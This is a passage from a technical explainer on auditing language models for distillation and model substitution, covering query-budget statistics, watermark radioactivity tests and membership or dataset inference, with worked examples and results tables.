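Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated gateways that sent 30 percent of requests to a substitute, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent. The betting test detected more than 99 percent of the gateways with a clearly different substitute, after an average of 28 queries for one substitute and 68 for another. It wrongly flagged 0.45 percent of honest gateways, compared with 2.35 percent for Wald's test. When the "substitute" was the same model with a slightly different sampling temperature, the betting test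 almost never reached a decision within its limit of 200 queries.

Two other studies of model substitution extend the idea. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) lets the auditor choose each prompt based on the replies so far. The versions of the method that learned during the audit detected substitution in every run after 78 to 130 queries. *SLICE* (2026) gives a range for the share of replies that were replaced, and the range remains valid however long the auditor continues. A similar range for the suspect's marker rate would suit a distillation audit, where it matters both whether there is an excess and how large it is.

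### What more queries cannot fix

More replies reduce the random error in a measured rate, but not the spread among innocent models. If their true rates have mean μ and standard deviation τ, the variance of their measured rates is

τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With a mean of 8 percent and a spread of 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the measured rates is 6.0 points at 63 replies, 5.1 at 561 and 5.0 at 10,000. Under a beta distribution, about one such assistant in 1,000 has a rate above 31 percent. A test of the rate alone that falsely flags only 0.1 percent of them could therefore never flag a student whose rate is 16 percent.

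If the assumed null rate is slightly too low, a larger sample can raise the false-positive rate, because the test then detects smaller differences, including ones unrelated to distillation. Suppose the auditor assumes a null rate of 1.67 percent and sets the threshold to keep false positives at or below 0.1 percent, but an innocent suspect's true rate is 2.5 percent. With 63 replies and a threshold of six, the actual false-positive rate is 0.5 percent. With 561 replies and a threshold of 21, it is 4.6 percent.

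Zhang and colleagues observed this effect when they set thresholds for a 5 percent false-positive rate and tested endpoints serving the correct model. The measured rate was between 5 and 8 percent with 4 queries, depending on the prompt, and between 12 and 18 percent with 32 queries. They conclude that larger query budgets need proportionally stronger calibration.

Repeated or similar prompts also add less information than their number suggests. If the auditor uses groups of m similar prompts, and replies within a group have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is roughly

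n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, 560 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, give about as much information as 200 independent ones. Such correlation could easily arise in an audit that asks for ten recipes, ten cover letters and so on, because a model may end each kind of answer in much the same way. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, repeating a prompt adds practically nothing. *Radioactive Feedback* used that setting in its audit and therefore sent each prompt once.

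Longer replies can't replace more replies. Zhang and colleagues show that evidence from independent requests adds up, whereas the symbols within one reply depend on each other, so a reply of 16 coin flips provides less evidence than 16 separate requests. For the closing question, even a 1,000-word reply provides only one observation because it has only one ending.

### How published budgets compare

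Yang and colleagues started with 1,000 prompts and dropped every one on which a Qwen student stopped mid-sentence, often because it had used up its token limit writing out its reasoning. This left 561 prompts; they did not use a power calculation to choose that number.

A sample of 561 replies is larger than some cases need and too small for others. It is about nine times the 63 replies needed to distinguish a true rate of 16 percent from a null rate of 1.67 percent. At that null rate, a test with 561 replies can detect a student with a true rate of just over 5 percent at the usual 95 percent power. If the null rate is 10 percent, however, the test detects a 16 percent student only about 88 percent of the time. An auditor who copies the number without measuring the null rate can't know whether it is large enough.

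The same paper's appendix describes a small experiment that shows how fast evidence accumulates for a token-level watermark. The teacher was a 500-million-parameter model that generates DNA sequences. At each step, it favoured a quarter of its 4,096 tokens, selected using a secret key. Yang and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter student on 2,000 of the teacher's sequences, then collected the student's continuations of 200 new *E. coli* prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, they detected the watermark in 45 percent of cases from one sequence, in 99.95 percent from ten, and in every case from 20 or more.

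This matches the theory well. When the auditor combines n independent sequences, the distance between marked and clean scores, in standard deviations, grows with √n. Detecting 45 percent of cases from one sequence implies a distance of about 2.2. With ten sequences the distance is about 7, so a miss is very unlikely, and four sequences should be enough for 95 percent power.

The experiment also shows why the threshold has to come from clean models. In theory, only 1 percent of clean sequences score above 2.33. The student's sequences exceeded that score 95.5 percent of the time, but when Yang and colleagues set the threshold using a student trained on unwatermarked DNA, the detection rate from one sequence was only 45 percent. The clean student's sequences must have scored above 2.33 more often than the theory predicts, which made the threshold much higher than 2.33.

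The IRIS results are the most detailed published test of query budgets calculated in advance, though they concern substitution, not distillation. For pairs of clearly different commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 64 queries to detect a gateway that replaced 5 percent of replies, 32 for 10 percent, 16 for 20 percent and 8 for 40 percent, which follows the 1/ε rule almost perfectly. They counted a gateway as detected if a batch of its replies looked more suspicious than an honest batch 95 percent of the time, a much weaker standard than a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

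Query budgets planned for fixed error rates often proved too small. For gateways that replaced 30 percent of replies, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a power of 90 percent would require an average of 112 queries. Actual power averaged 73 percent, and only 17.8 percent of the model pairs reached the 90 percent target. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to calibration, because they had estimated the rates for each pair from only about 33 responses.

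A distillation auditor has the same difficulty estimating p₁, and probably a worse one. The auditor can train a few students, but can't be sure that the suspect's developer used a similar model, data mix or training method. It is safer to plan with an upper bound for the null rate and a low estimate for the student rate, and to treat the formula's result as the minimum number of queries. Score-based distillation seems to need a similar number, since the weakest marked students in *Radioactive Feedback* still outscored every reference model at about 400 queries.

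### Queries, tokens and computing

Comparing audits by their number of queries can be misleading, because a query may produce one digit or several thousand words. Yang and colleagues capped replies at 1,024 tokens, so 561 replies contain at most about 574,000 tokens and 63 replies at most about 65,000. Chang and colleagues sent 1,900 prompts per suspect, little more than three times as many as Yang and colleagues, but sampled around 10 million tokens and scored about a tenth of them. Ten DNA sequences are also not comparable with ten chat replies, because a sequence provides a separate small piece of evidence at nearly every token, whereas a reply provides one yes or no about the closing question.

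The third requirement is the auditor's own computing, which the operator of the suspect never sees. Before they could test any suspect, Chang and colleagues had the teacher answer 512 prompts under each of 1,000 keys, for a total of 512,000 answers. *Betting against the simulator* generates eight replies from a local copy of the advertised model for each query to the service, so its 78 to 130 queries also required 624 to 1,040 local replies.

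For the closing question, the main work that is easy to overlook is measuring innocent models. Comparing the suspect with 20 other assistants on the same 561 prompts takes 11,220 replies from those assistants, and the judge has to read all of them. Dividing the queries among many models is usually better than questioning a few at length. With the spread of 5 percentage points assumed above, 100 replies from each of 20 assistants would give the average innocent rate with a standard error of 1.3 points. Taking the same 2,000 replies from only two assistants would raise the standard error to 3.6 points, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about how widely innocent models differ.

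## How do radioactivity tests find token-level watermarks, and what access do they need?

A student that trains on text with a token-level watermark picks up only a weakened version of the watermark's tilt in word choice, a trace researchers call radioactivity. An auditor can't count this trace reply by reply, as with a closing question, and needs the secret key and a great deal of text to find it. Because the key is random, the auditor can skip the survey of other assistants that the closing question needs.

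### Radioactive images

The idea and the name come from image recognition. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) wanted to test whether someone had trained a classifier on a particular set of images. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and compares them with a list of weights for each class, such as "cat". The researchers picked a random direction u for each class and slightly changed the pixels of that class's images so that their features moved in that direction. The labels stayed correct and the changes were invisible.

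A classifier that trains on these images learns that a shift towards u is weak evidence for the class, so the weights w for that class tilt towards u. The test measures the tilt with the cosine similarity:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine is 1 if u and w point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the classifier never saw the marked images, u is a random direction, and the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, a cosine of 0.2 would be 4.5 standard deviations above average. The test then combines the evidence from all the classes (1,000 in the main experiments).

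This version needs the suspect's weights. Because a network trained from scratch develops its own features, the tester also runs unmarked images through both the suspect and the network that made the marks, then fits a linear map between their features. With 1 percent of the training images marked, the p-value for a standard network was about 10⁻⁴.

When the suspect's weights are hidden, the test compares the suspect's loss on marked and unmarked images. A lower loss on the marked images suggests that the suspect trained on them. The tester needs the suspect's confidence scores as well as its answers, and the method worked only when at least 20 percent of the training images were marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues also trained a copy of the suspect on the suspect's confidence scores, then examined the copy's weights. This brought the p-value below 0.001 with 2 percent of the images marked.

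### Green lists

The simplest token-level watermark for text is the green list, which Ma and colleagues tested under the name KGW. Before producing each token, the generator hashes the secret key together with the last few tokens (the context window) and uses the result to label a share γ of the vocabulary as green. It then adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.

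Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" a probability of 40 percent, "warm" 30, "nice" 20 and "mild" 10. The key makes "warm" and "mild" green. With δ = 1, the watermark multiplies the weight of each green word by e, about 2.72. After rescaling, the probabilities are 24 percent for "sunny", 48 for "warm", 12 for "nice" and 16 for "mild", so the chance of a green word has risen from 40 to 64 percent.

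Anyone with the key can recompute the green lists for a text, count its green tokens and calculate the same z-score as in the rate test, with γ as the null rate. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If 130 are green, the z-score is 4.2 and the p-value is roughly 0.00001.

### The Gumbel method and TextSeal

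The green list distorts the model's probabilities, which can make answers worse. The Gumbel method leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random numbers that the generator uses to choose between words. The key and the context window give every candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the token's probability. If the numbers for "sunny", "warm", "nice" and "mild" are 0.30, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.70, the four results are 0.05, 0.58, 0.08 and 0.03, and the generator writes "warm". Averaged over all possible keys, this rule picks each word exactly as often as the model's own probabilities require.

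The chosen tokens tend to have high R, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. Unmarked tokens score 1 on average, while "warm" in this example scores 1.9. Neither method can mark a token that the context almost fully determines, such as the second half of a familiar name.

With a single key, the Gumbel method always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, restores variety by using two keys. For each token, the generator picks the main key with 90 percent probability and the other key with 10 percent. The detector can't determine which key produced a token, so it averages the scores under both, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. It can also give more weight to tokens where a small helper model gives several words a substantial probability, since those tokens carry most of the watermark.

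Readers don't seem to notice the TextSeal watermark. In 6,000 blind comparisons in five languages, the majority verdict was a tie in 79 percent, for the watermarked answer in 643 and for the unmarked one in 620. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 70.6 percent both with and without the watermark at the lower of two temperatures, although code scores dropped by one or two points.

A successor, *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, October 2026), merges the two keys into one virtual key, which the detector can score directly. When answers are equally varied, this detects 8 to 22 percentage points more of the teacher's own 100-token answers. *TextSeal2* also reports that OpenAI now deploys a watermark called textGrain. Like Google's SynthID-Text, textGrain preserves the model's word probabilities on average, so radioactivity results for such watermarks are more relevant to today's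 commercial models than results for green lists.

### What a student inherits

Suppose 65 percent of a teacher's tokens are green, and a student trained on its text produces 51 percent green tokens, compared with 50 percent for an innocent model. The student's expected z-score is 0.3 over 200 tokens, which is indistinguishable from chance, but 6.3 over 100,000 tokens. Detecting this student with 95 percent power at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent takes about 56,000 tokens, according to the sample-size formula for the rate test.

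The real problem is harder because the hash function gives each context its own green list, unrelated to the others, so the student doesn't learn a general preference for green words. A student that has learned to write "warm" after "Tomorrow will be" has learned nothing about which words are green after "The soup was". It can show the watermark only in contexts it saw in the teacher's text.

The length of the context window therefore matters a lot. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 contexts of one token, about a billion of two and about 33 trillion of three. With a longer window, a student sees any one context less often in training, and that context comes up again less often in an audit.

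### Four kinds of access

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first radioactivity tests for language models. The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. The green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary, the window was two tokens and δ was 3. The researchers trained the student, the older Llama-1-7B, on data in which the share of watermarked text ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

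The test depends on whether the auditor can run the suspect model's weights or only read its replies, and on whether the auditor has the text that the model was trained on.

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights feeds watermarked teacher text through the model and checks whether the token it predicts at each position is green. This tests the suspect in the same contexts where the watermark influenced the teacher's choice of tokens. An auditor who can see only the suspect's output gives it prompts from the teacher's data and scores its replies, but only at contexts that also occur in watermarked teacher text. If the auditor doesn't have the training text, fresh watermarked text of a similar kind can serve as the input in the first test and determine which contexts to score in the second.

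| Access to the suspect | Training text held? | Tokens scored | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 225,000 | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Text only | Yes | 600,000 | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 225,000 | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text only | No | 600,000 | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row describes the usual distillation audit. The auditor had to collect about 1.5 million tokens to get 600,000 usable ones. Sander and colleagues estimate that collecting the 1.5 million takes around 10,000 queries with short answers.

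A provider may be in a better position than that row suggests if it has stored the answers it sold to suspicious accounts, because it then holds some of the training text, mixed with answers the distiller threw away. In the tests with access to the model's weights and 5 percent of the training data watermarked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when one in a thousand of the stored texts had been in the training data, 10⁻¹⁶ when one in twenty had, and below 10⁻³⁰ when one in ten had. Stored answers would help much less if the distiller bought transcripts from a reseller, because the provider wouldn't know which customers' answers to use.

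Longer windows greatly weakened the trace. With all the training data marked and 30,000 tokens scored in the text-only setting, the average p-value for the green-list method was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. The Gumbel method showed the same pattern. The watermark in the teacher's own text was about equally easy to detect at all three lengths, so a provider could choose a long window without noticing that it was losing most of its ability to detect students.

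### Why repeated sequences count only once

The z-score assumes that whether one token is green is independent of the others, but text repeats phrases. With a three-token window, if "hand" is green after "on the other", it is green there every time. Suppose an innocent suspect writes "on the other hand" 500 times in 100,000 tokens, with half the vocabulary green. If the key happens to make "hand" green in that context, the text has 250 more green tokens than expected, or 1.6 standard deviations. A few such phrases could get the suspect accused. The test therefore scores each combination of context and next token only once.

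Sander and colleagues found that counting each combination once wasn't enough, because their prompts came from the teacher and carried its watermark. A suspect that repeats a phrase from its prompt also repeats the teacher's green tokens. In the text-only setting, the test still gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text.

The corrected test skips any context that already appears in the prompt or, when the auditor feeds text through the weights, earlier in the model's input. The average p-value for models not trained on watermarked text then rose to 0.42 when the auditor had only the model's text output and 0.46 when the auditor had the weights, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give.

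### A watermark designed for the student

One way to strengthen the trace is to choose the marked words with the student's training in mind. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, keep the green list but replace the constant bonus δ. Their generator consults a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and asks how much training on each candidate token would raise the proxy's overall probability of writing green tokens. Calculating this exactly for every token would be too slow, so they derive an approximation:

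Δ_v = q_v (1[v is green] − L)

Here, q_v is the proxy's probability for token v, L is its total probability for green tokens, and 1[v is green] is 1 if v is green and 0 otherwise. The generator multiplies Δ by a strength λ and adds the result to the token's score.

If the proxy gives the same probabilities as the teacher in the weather example, L is 0.4. The formula then gives +0.18 for "warm", +0.06 for "mild", −0.08 for "nice" and −0.16 for "sunny". The largest bonus goes to the green word with the higher probability under the proxy, which is also the one a student can most easily learn to favour. Where the proxy gives one word almost all the probability, all the values are close to zero, so the watermark has little effect.

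The test uses beginnings of fresh teacher answers, each ending in a different pair of tokens, and measures the average probability g that the suspect's next token is green. With weights, the auditor reads this probability directly. With text only, the auditor samples one next token after each beginning and counts the green ones. Over n beginnings, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Under this cautious bound, the test needs about 34,500 beginnings to reach a p-value of 0.001 for a suspect that chooses green tokens 51 percent of the time when 50 percent is expected. The text-only version needs about 34,500 requests, each for a single token. The service must also let the auditor supply the start of an answer for the suspect to continue, which not every chat service allows.

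Xu and colleagues compared the new watermark with the ordinary green list on grade-school maths, at strengths that left the teacher about equally accurate. They trained 100 students on each kind of watermarked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the most realistic setting, the auditor had text-only access, didn't hold the training text and used a proxy from a different model family. At a threshold that flagged none of the students trained on unmarked text, the test detected 55 percent of those trained on text with the new watermark and 24 percent of those trained on green-list text.

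The teacher was much less accurate with either watermark. Its accuracy was 67 percent with the new watermark and 66 percent with the green list, while Ma and colleagues measured 88.8 percent for the same model without a watermark, under somewhat different conditions. Much of the loss is due to the watermark's strength. The λ of 140 used in this comparison would make "warm" all but certain in the weather example. Few providers would accept such a loss for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to watermark only the traffic they suspect of distillation. The test would then again depend on catching the right accounts, which an audit of the student was supposed to avoid.

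### From words to gradients

Chang and colleagues instead kept the watermark gentle and improved the detector. They first examined the internals of student models, using full access to the weights. They trained two copies of the same model on answers to the same prompts, but watermarked the answers for only one copy. Subtracting the change that both copies shared left a small change that only the watermark could explain.

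They then moved the marked student's weights in different directions and, at each point, ran a test that requires access to the weights. A small step along the watermark direction destroyed the signal, while much larger steps along the direction of ordinary learning left it detectable. They call the region where the signal persists a watermark basin. The experiment covers only one student and one key, so it helps motivate the detector but doesn't prove that all students behave this way.

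An outside auditor can't see the suspect's weights, so the detector estimates the watermark direction from text. It works as follows:

1. **Prepare a probe.** The auditor takes a small model with no connection to the watermark, adds a set of trainable weights and trains them briefly on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher. After that, the probe never changes.
2. **Turn text into gradients.** For each prompt x and answer y, the auditor calculates g(x, y) = ∇ log P(y | x), the direction in which to adjust the probe's added weights to make it more likely to write that answer. Averaging over all the suspect's answers gives one direction for the suspect. Averaging over the teacher's answers under each key gives one direction per key. A fixed random projection shortens each of them to 8,192 numbers.
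3. **Remove what ordinary models have in common.** The auditor collects answers from 43 public models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and subtracts these from the suspect's direction and from every key's.
4. **Score the alignment.** The score S(k) is the cosine similarity between what remains of the suspect's direction and what remains of key k's.

The p-value is the rank of the real key's score among those of 999 decoy keys.

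An example with two-number gradients shows why the third step matters. The first number represents the task, solving maths problems, and the second represents the watermark. The suspect's gradient is (10, 1), the real key's is (10, 0.9) and a decoy's is (10, −1). The suspect's cosine is almost exactly 1 with the real key and 0.98 with the decoy, because the task number dominates all three gradients. Removing the task number changes the cosines to 1 and −1. Real gradients never separate this cleanly, but the third step raised detection from 70 to 92 percent at a 5 percent false-positive rate with a one-token window.

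The auditor needs only text from the suspect and the teacher's answers under each key, not the distiller's prompts or the training text. The method doesn't use the watermark's detector, so it works for any keyed watermark.

### Detection rates

Chang and colleagues trained up to 50 students from each of 24 starting models, a total of 1,200 per window length. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the TextSeal watermark, and the students learned from 1,900 of its solutions to maths problems. The table compares the gradient test with Sander and colleagues' 2024 text-only token test on the same replies.

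| Context window | False-positive rate | Gradient test | Token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5% | 92% | 71% |
| 1 token | 1% | 86% | 52% |
| 1 token | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 5% | 86% | 52% |
| 2 tokens | 1% | 78% | 29% |
| 2 tokens | 0.1% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 tokens | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 tokens | 1% | 65% | 7% |
| 3 tokens | 0.1% | 45% | 1% |

The gradient test is better in every row. It also loses power as the window grows, which suggests that it relies partly on contexts that occur in both the student's training data and the auditor's samples.

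The token test does far worse here than in the 2024 experiments, although all of the students' training data was marked. The earlier experiments used a stronger watermark that distorted the teacher's word choices, and updated all of the student's weights. Chang and colleagues trained only a set of added weights, using a method called LoRA that needs less computation. In the 2024 study, using a version of LoRA raised the p-value in one test from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹.

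The rank of the LoRA addition, which determines its size, also strongly affects the gradient test. With a three-token window and a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test detected 16 percent of students at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512, the rank used for the table. Distillation would probably be easier to detect if a company trained all of a student's weights instead of a small addition.

Detection rates also varied widely between students. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the gradient test detected 92 percent of students built on Qwen3-8B-Instruct but none of those built on Gemma-2-2B. Chang and colleagues argue that the missed students mostly failed to learn the task, so a distiller can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. That fits the Gemma students, which solved 6 percent of the test problems, but not the students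 built on the base version of Qwen3-8B, which solved 87 percent and were detected only 24 percent of the time. Accuracy after training is also an imperfect measure of what a student learned from the teacher, since some of the starting models could already do maths.

With a one-token window, the token test detected 88 percent of the Gemma-2-2B students, and the gradient test detected only 7 percent. Both tests use the same replies, so an auditor could run both and halve the p-value threshold for each.

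The choice of watermark and teacher also matters. For each watermark in the next table, the researchers trained 50 students from the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows results under the hardest conditions, a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| Watermark | Gradient test | Token test |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 100% | 0% |
| TextSeal | 84% | 2% |
| SynthID-Text | 78% | 4% |
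| Green list | 34% | 2% |

The SynthID-Text result is encouraging for Google and Anthropic, which use versions of that watermark. A stronger form of the token test gives more weight to positions where the teacher could plausibly have produced several different tokens. With a one-token window, this weighting raised the test's detection rate from 8 to 38 percent for SynthID-Text and from 28 to 60 percent for TextSeal, so it would narrow the gap between the tests in the first table.

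With TextSeal and a three-token window, the gradient test detected all the students of Llama-3.1-8B but only 30 percent of those of gpt-oss-120B, the largest teacher. The token test detected 64 percent and 2 percent, respectively. The token test's results seem to depend on how repetitively the students write. Students of the Llama teacher repeated 92 percent of their two-word contexts, while students of gpt-oss-120B repeated 65 percent.

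A distiller can also weaken the trace by collecting answers at a low temperature, where the teacher nearly always picks its most likely word. A short window is better for detecting distillation, including at low temperatures. When the temperature dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, the gradient test's detection rate fell from 88 to 22 percent with a three-token window, but only from 100 to 99 percent with a one-token window.

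All of these audits used prompts of the same kind as those in the student's training data and, by default, the same system prompt. An outside auditor would have to guess both.

### How much text and computing the gradient test needs

The detector used only the first 512 tokens of each of the suspect's 1,900 replies, about a million of the 10 million tokens collected. An auditor could presumably pay for about a tenth as many tokens by stopping each reply at 512. These students had learned from reasoning traces, so the first 512 tokens would be mostly reasoning. If a hosted service hides its model's reasoning, the auditor would have to test a different kind of text, and the detection rates may not hold.

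Chang and colleagues also measured how detection grows with the amount of text, from 5 replies to 1,878, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. With windows of one or two tokens, the gradient test detected all 100 students once it had 0.6 million tokens, or about 110 replies at the experiment's average of roughly 5,500 tokens each. With a three-token window, the same amount of text brought the test within 8 percentage points of its final detection rate, and the remaining gain took nearly twenty times as much text.

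The token test's detection rate peaked at around half a million tokens and then fell, because later text adds mainly rare contexts, which contain noise and no signal. The common contexts, where the student has learned something, appear early and count only once. The gradient test's detection rate never fell as text was added. With either test, the auditor should fix the amount of text in advance, as in a rate test.

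Preparing the keys took most of the computing, roughly 450 hours, and testing each suspect then took only about 1.6 hours. The auditor has to repeat the preparation for each new teacher. If each took as long, covering all 19 watermarked models on Anthropic's list would take about 8,550 hours, but commercial models probably need much more computing to run than the 14-billion-parameter teacher in the experiment.

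The probe is a smaller concern because it doesn't have to come from the suspect's model family. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, Llama probes detected 67 to 72 percent of the Qwen students, compared with 69 to 89 percent for Qwen probes. A probe with a much smaller vocabulary detected 34 percent. Detection fell further without the brief training on the teacher's answers, to 6 percent when the probe had no added weights.

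## Can membership inference or dataset inference do the same job?

A marker can't help with answers that a distiller collected before the provider planted it, as in Alibaba's 2026 campaign. Membership inference and dataset inference need no marker. A provider could use them to look for signs that a model was trained on particular texts, such as answers the provider sold. They can work well if the auditor can read the suspect model's token probabilities and has many candidate texts. If the auditor sees only the model's replies, they are much weaker and need far more queries than a rate test.

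### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to decide whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers call such a text a member. The simplest score is the suspect's average loss on the text, the same kind of loss that fine-tuning minimises:

ℓ_S(x) = −(1/L) Σₜ log P_S(xₜ | x_<ₜ)

Here, L is the number of tokens in text x, and P_S is the probability the suspect assigns to each token. A low loss suggests membership.

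Loss alone is a poor test of membership because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the suspect's loss is 1.2 on a routine thank-you letter it never saw and 2.9 on a poem it trained on, so the letter looks more like a member. A reference model that saw neither text might have losses of 1.3 on the letter and 3.4 on the poem. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the reference model's gives 0.1 for the letter and 0.5 for the poem, so the poem now looks more like a member.

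Shokri and colleagues introduced the use of such comparison models in 2017, under the name shadow models. The attacker trains them to imitate the target, knows exactly what went into each one, and learns how a model's output differs between members and other texts. LiRA, one of the strongest current versions, trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so about half of them have seen any given text. It then calculates a likelihood ratio:

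Λ(x) = p(ℓ_S(x) | models that saw x) / p(ℓ_S(x) | models that did not)

For example, suppose models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.0 on it, other models average 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the losses follow bell curves and the suspect's loss is 2.05, the ratio is 2.7, meaning that this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the suspect was trained on the text as if it was not.

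To compute these scores, the auditor needs the suspect model's probabilities for text that the model didn't generate, and many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities. The auditor also needs the candidate texts, which in a distillation audit would be the answers that the provider sold to suspicious accounts, if it stored them.

In return, a positive result would be more specific than one from a watermark like Claude's, because it would concern particular answers, and the provider knows which accounts bought them.

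### How well it works on language models

Studies usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters and tested them with the LiRA attack, using 128 reference models for each target. When the targets had seen their training data once, in the amount that scaling laws recommend for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was only 0.553. For one mid-sized model, about half of all the texts tested were in its training data, compared with 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, so an auditor who relied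 on these scores would have been wrong about the other 287.

Distillation should be easier to detect than ordinary pretraining because the dataset is smaller, the developer often trains on it several times, and the model sees it late in training. Hayes and colleagues found that each factor can matter. Training a small model twice on half of its data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts seen late in training were also easier to identify, though dataset size had a less consistent effect.

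Results on fine-tuned models are better. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets for a method that uses a reference model. Methods without a reference model scored about 0.6.

Even an AUC of 0.826 isn't enough to support a reliable accusation based on one text. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method detected 19.8 percent of the members of one dataset. At 0.1 percent, it detected 2.6 percent of the members of another. Both detection rates were well above those of competing methods.

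### Membership inference from text alone

An auditor who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by sampling. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, do this for each word of the candidate text. They send the suspect model all the preceding words, ask for the next word, and repeat the request M times. The share of replies that match the real next word estimates its probability.

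With few samples, most words would get an estimate of zero, so the method gives partial credit for words with a similar meaning. A separate model turns words into lists of numbers, and a reply earns

K = exp((cosine similarity − 1) / τ)

where τ sets how generous the credit is. With τ = 0.1, an exact match earns 1 and a word with a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.14. Averaging the logarithms of the estimated probabilities over the whole text gives an estimated log-likelihood, LL.

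The researchers estimate LL three times: with no extra text in front, after seven known non-members, and after seven known members. The final score is

(LL_non-member − LL_member) / LL_none

On short texts from Wikipedia, the method had an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it detected 67, 37 and 22 percent of members.

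The benchmark makes these figures hard to interpret. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) built it from Wikipedia events, counting those added in 2015 and 2016 as members and those from March to September 2025 as non-members. A test could do well just by telling older events from newer ones. Hayes and colleagues warn that date-based benchmarks have produced AUCs of around 0.8 for methods that barely beat guessing in controlled trials.

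Putting known members and non-members in front of the text may make this problem worse. Doing so raised one model's AUC from 0.59 to 0.85 on an older benchmark that was also split by date. These examples came from the same two date groups as the candidate texts, so the score may partly measure which group a candidate resembles. When Niu and colleagues replaced them with correctly labelled examples from GitHub, the AUC dropped to 0.57. They attribute the drop to the change of subject matter, which is also plausible.

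Yi and Li tested their text-only method on a second benchmark, MIMIR, which takes members from the training part of a collection and non-members from the test part of the same collection. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.91 on maths problems but 0.57 on general web pages and 0.54 on Hacker News posts. The method needed 100 samples per word to reach these scores.

Another approach samples whole continuations of a text's opening and measures how many word sequences they share with the original. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) found that this works better with more samples, but newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

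An auditor testing for distillation would also struggle to find known members to put in front of the text, because the provider can't tell which answers the distiller kept. When Niu and colleagues used synthetic examples instead, the AUC on the older benchmark fell from 0.85 to 0.75.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests a collection of texts at once. Each text gives only weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores across the collection and compares the result with the average for similar texts that the suspect model was certainly not trained on.

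*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced a way to detect stolen image classifiers, including copies made by distillation. It relies on the fact that a classifier is usually more certain about its training images than about new ones. The method needed only 50 training images to establish theft with more than 99 percent confidence. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models. The adapted version calculates many membership scores for each text, uses part of the data to learn which scores separate training texts from new ones, and runs a statistical test on the rest.

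The benefit of pooling is easy to calculate. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC corresponds to a gap between the group averages of

d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a power of 95 percent, the number of texts needed in each group is about

n = 2 × ((3.09 + 1.645) / d)²

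The table applies this to some of the AUCs above. The last column assumes that the distiller used only a tenth of the candidate texts. The gap is then a tenth as large, so the test needs a hundred times as many texts.

| AUC for one text | Source of the AUC | Texts per group | If the distiller used a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.553 | Pretrained model, 1 billion parameters | 1,260 | 126,000 |
| 0.571 | Text-only test, general web pages | 700 | 70,000 |
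| 0.699 | Pretrained model, 85 million parameters | 82 | 8,200 |
| 0.826 | Fine-tuned models | 26 | 2,550 |

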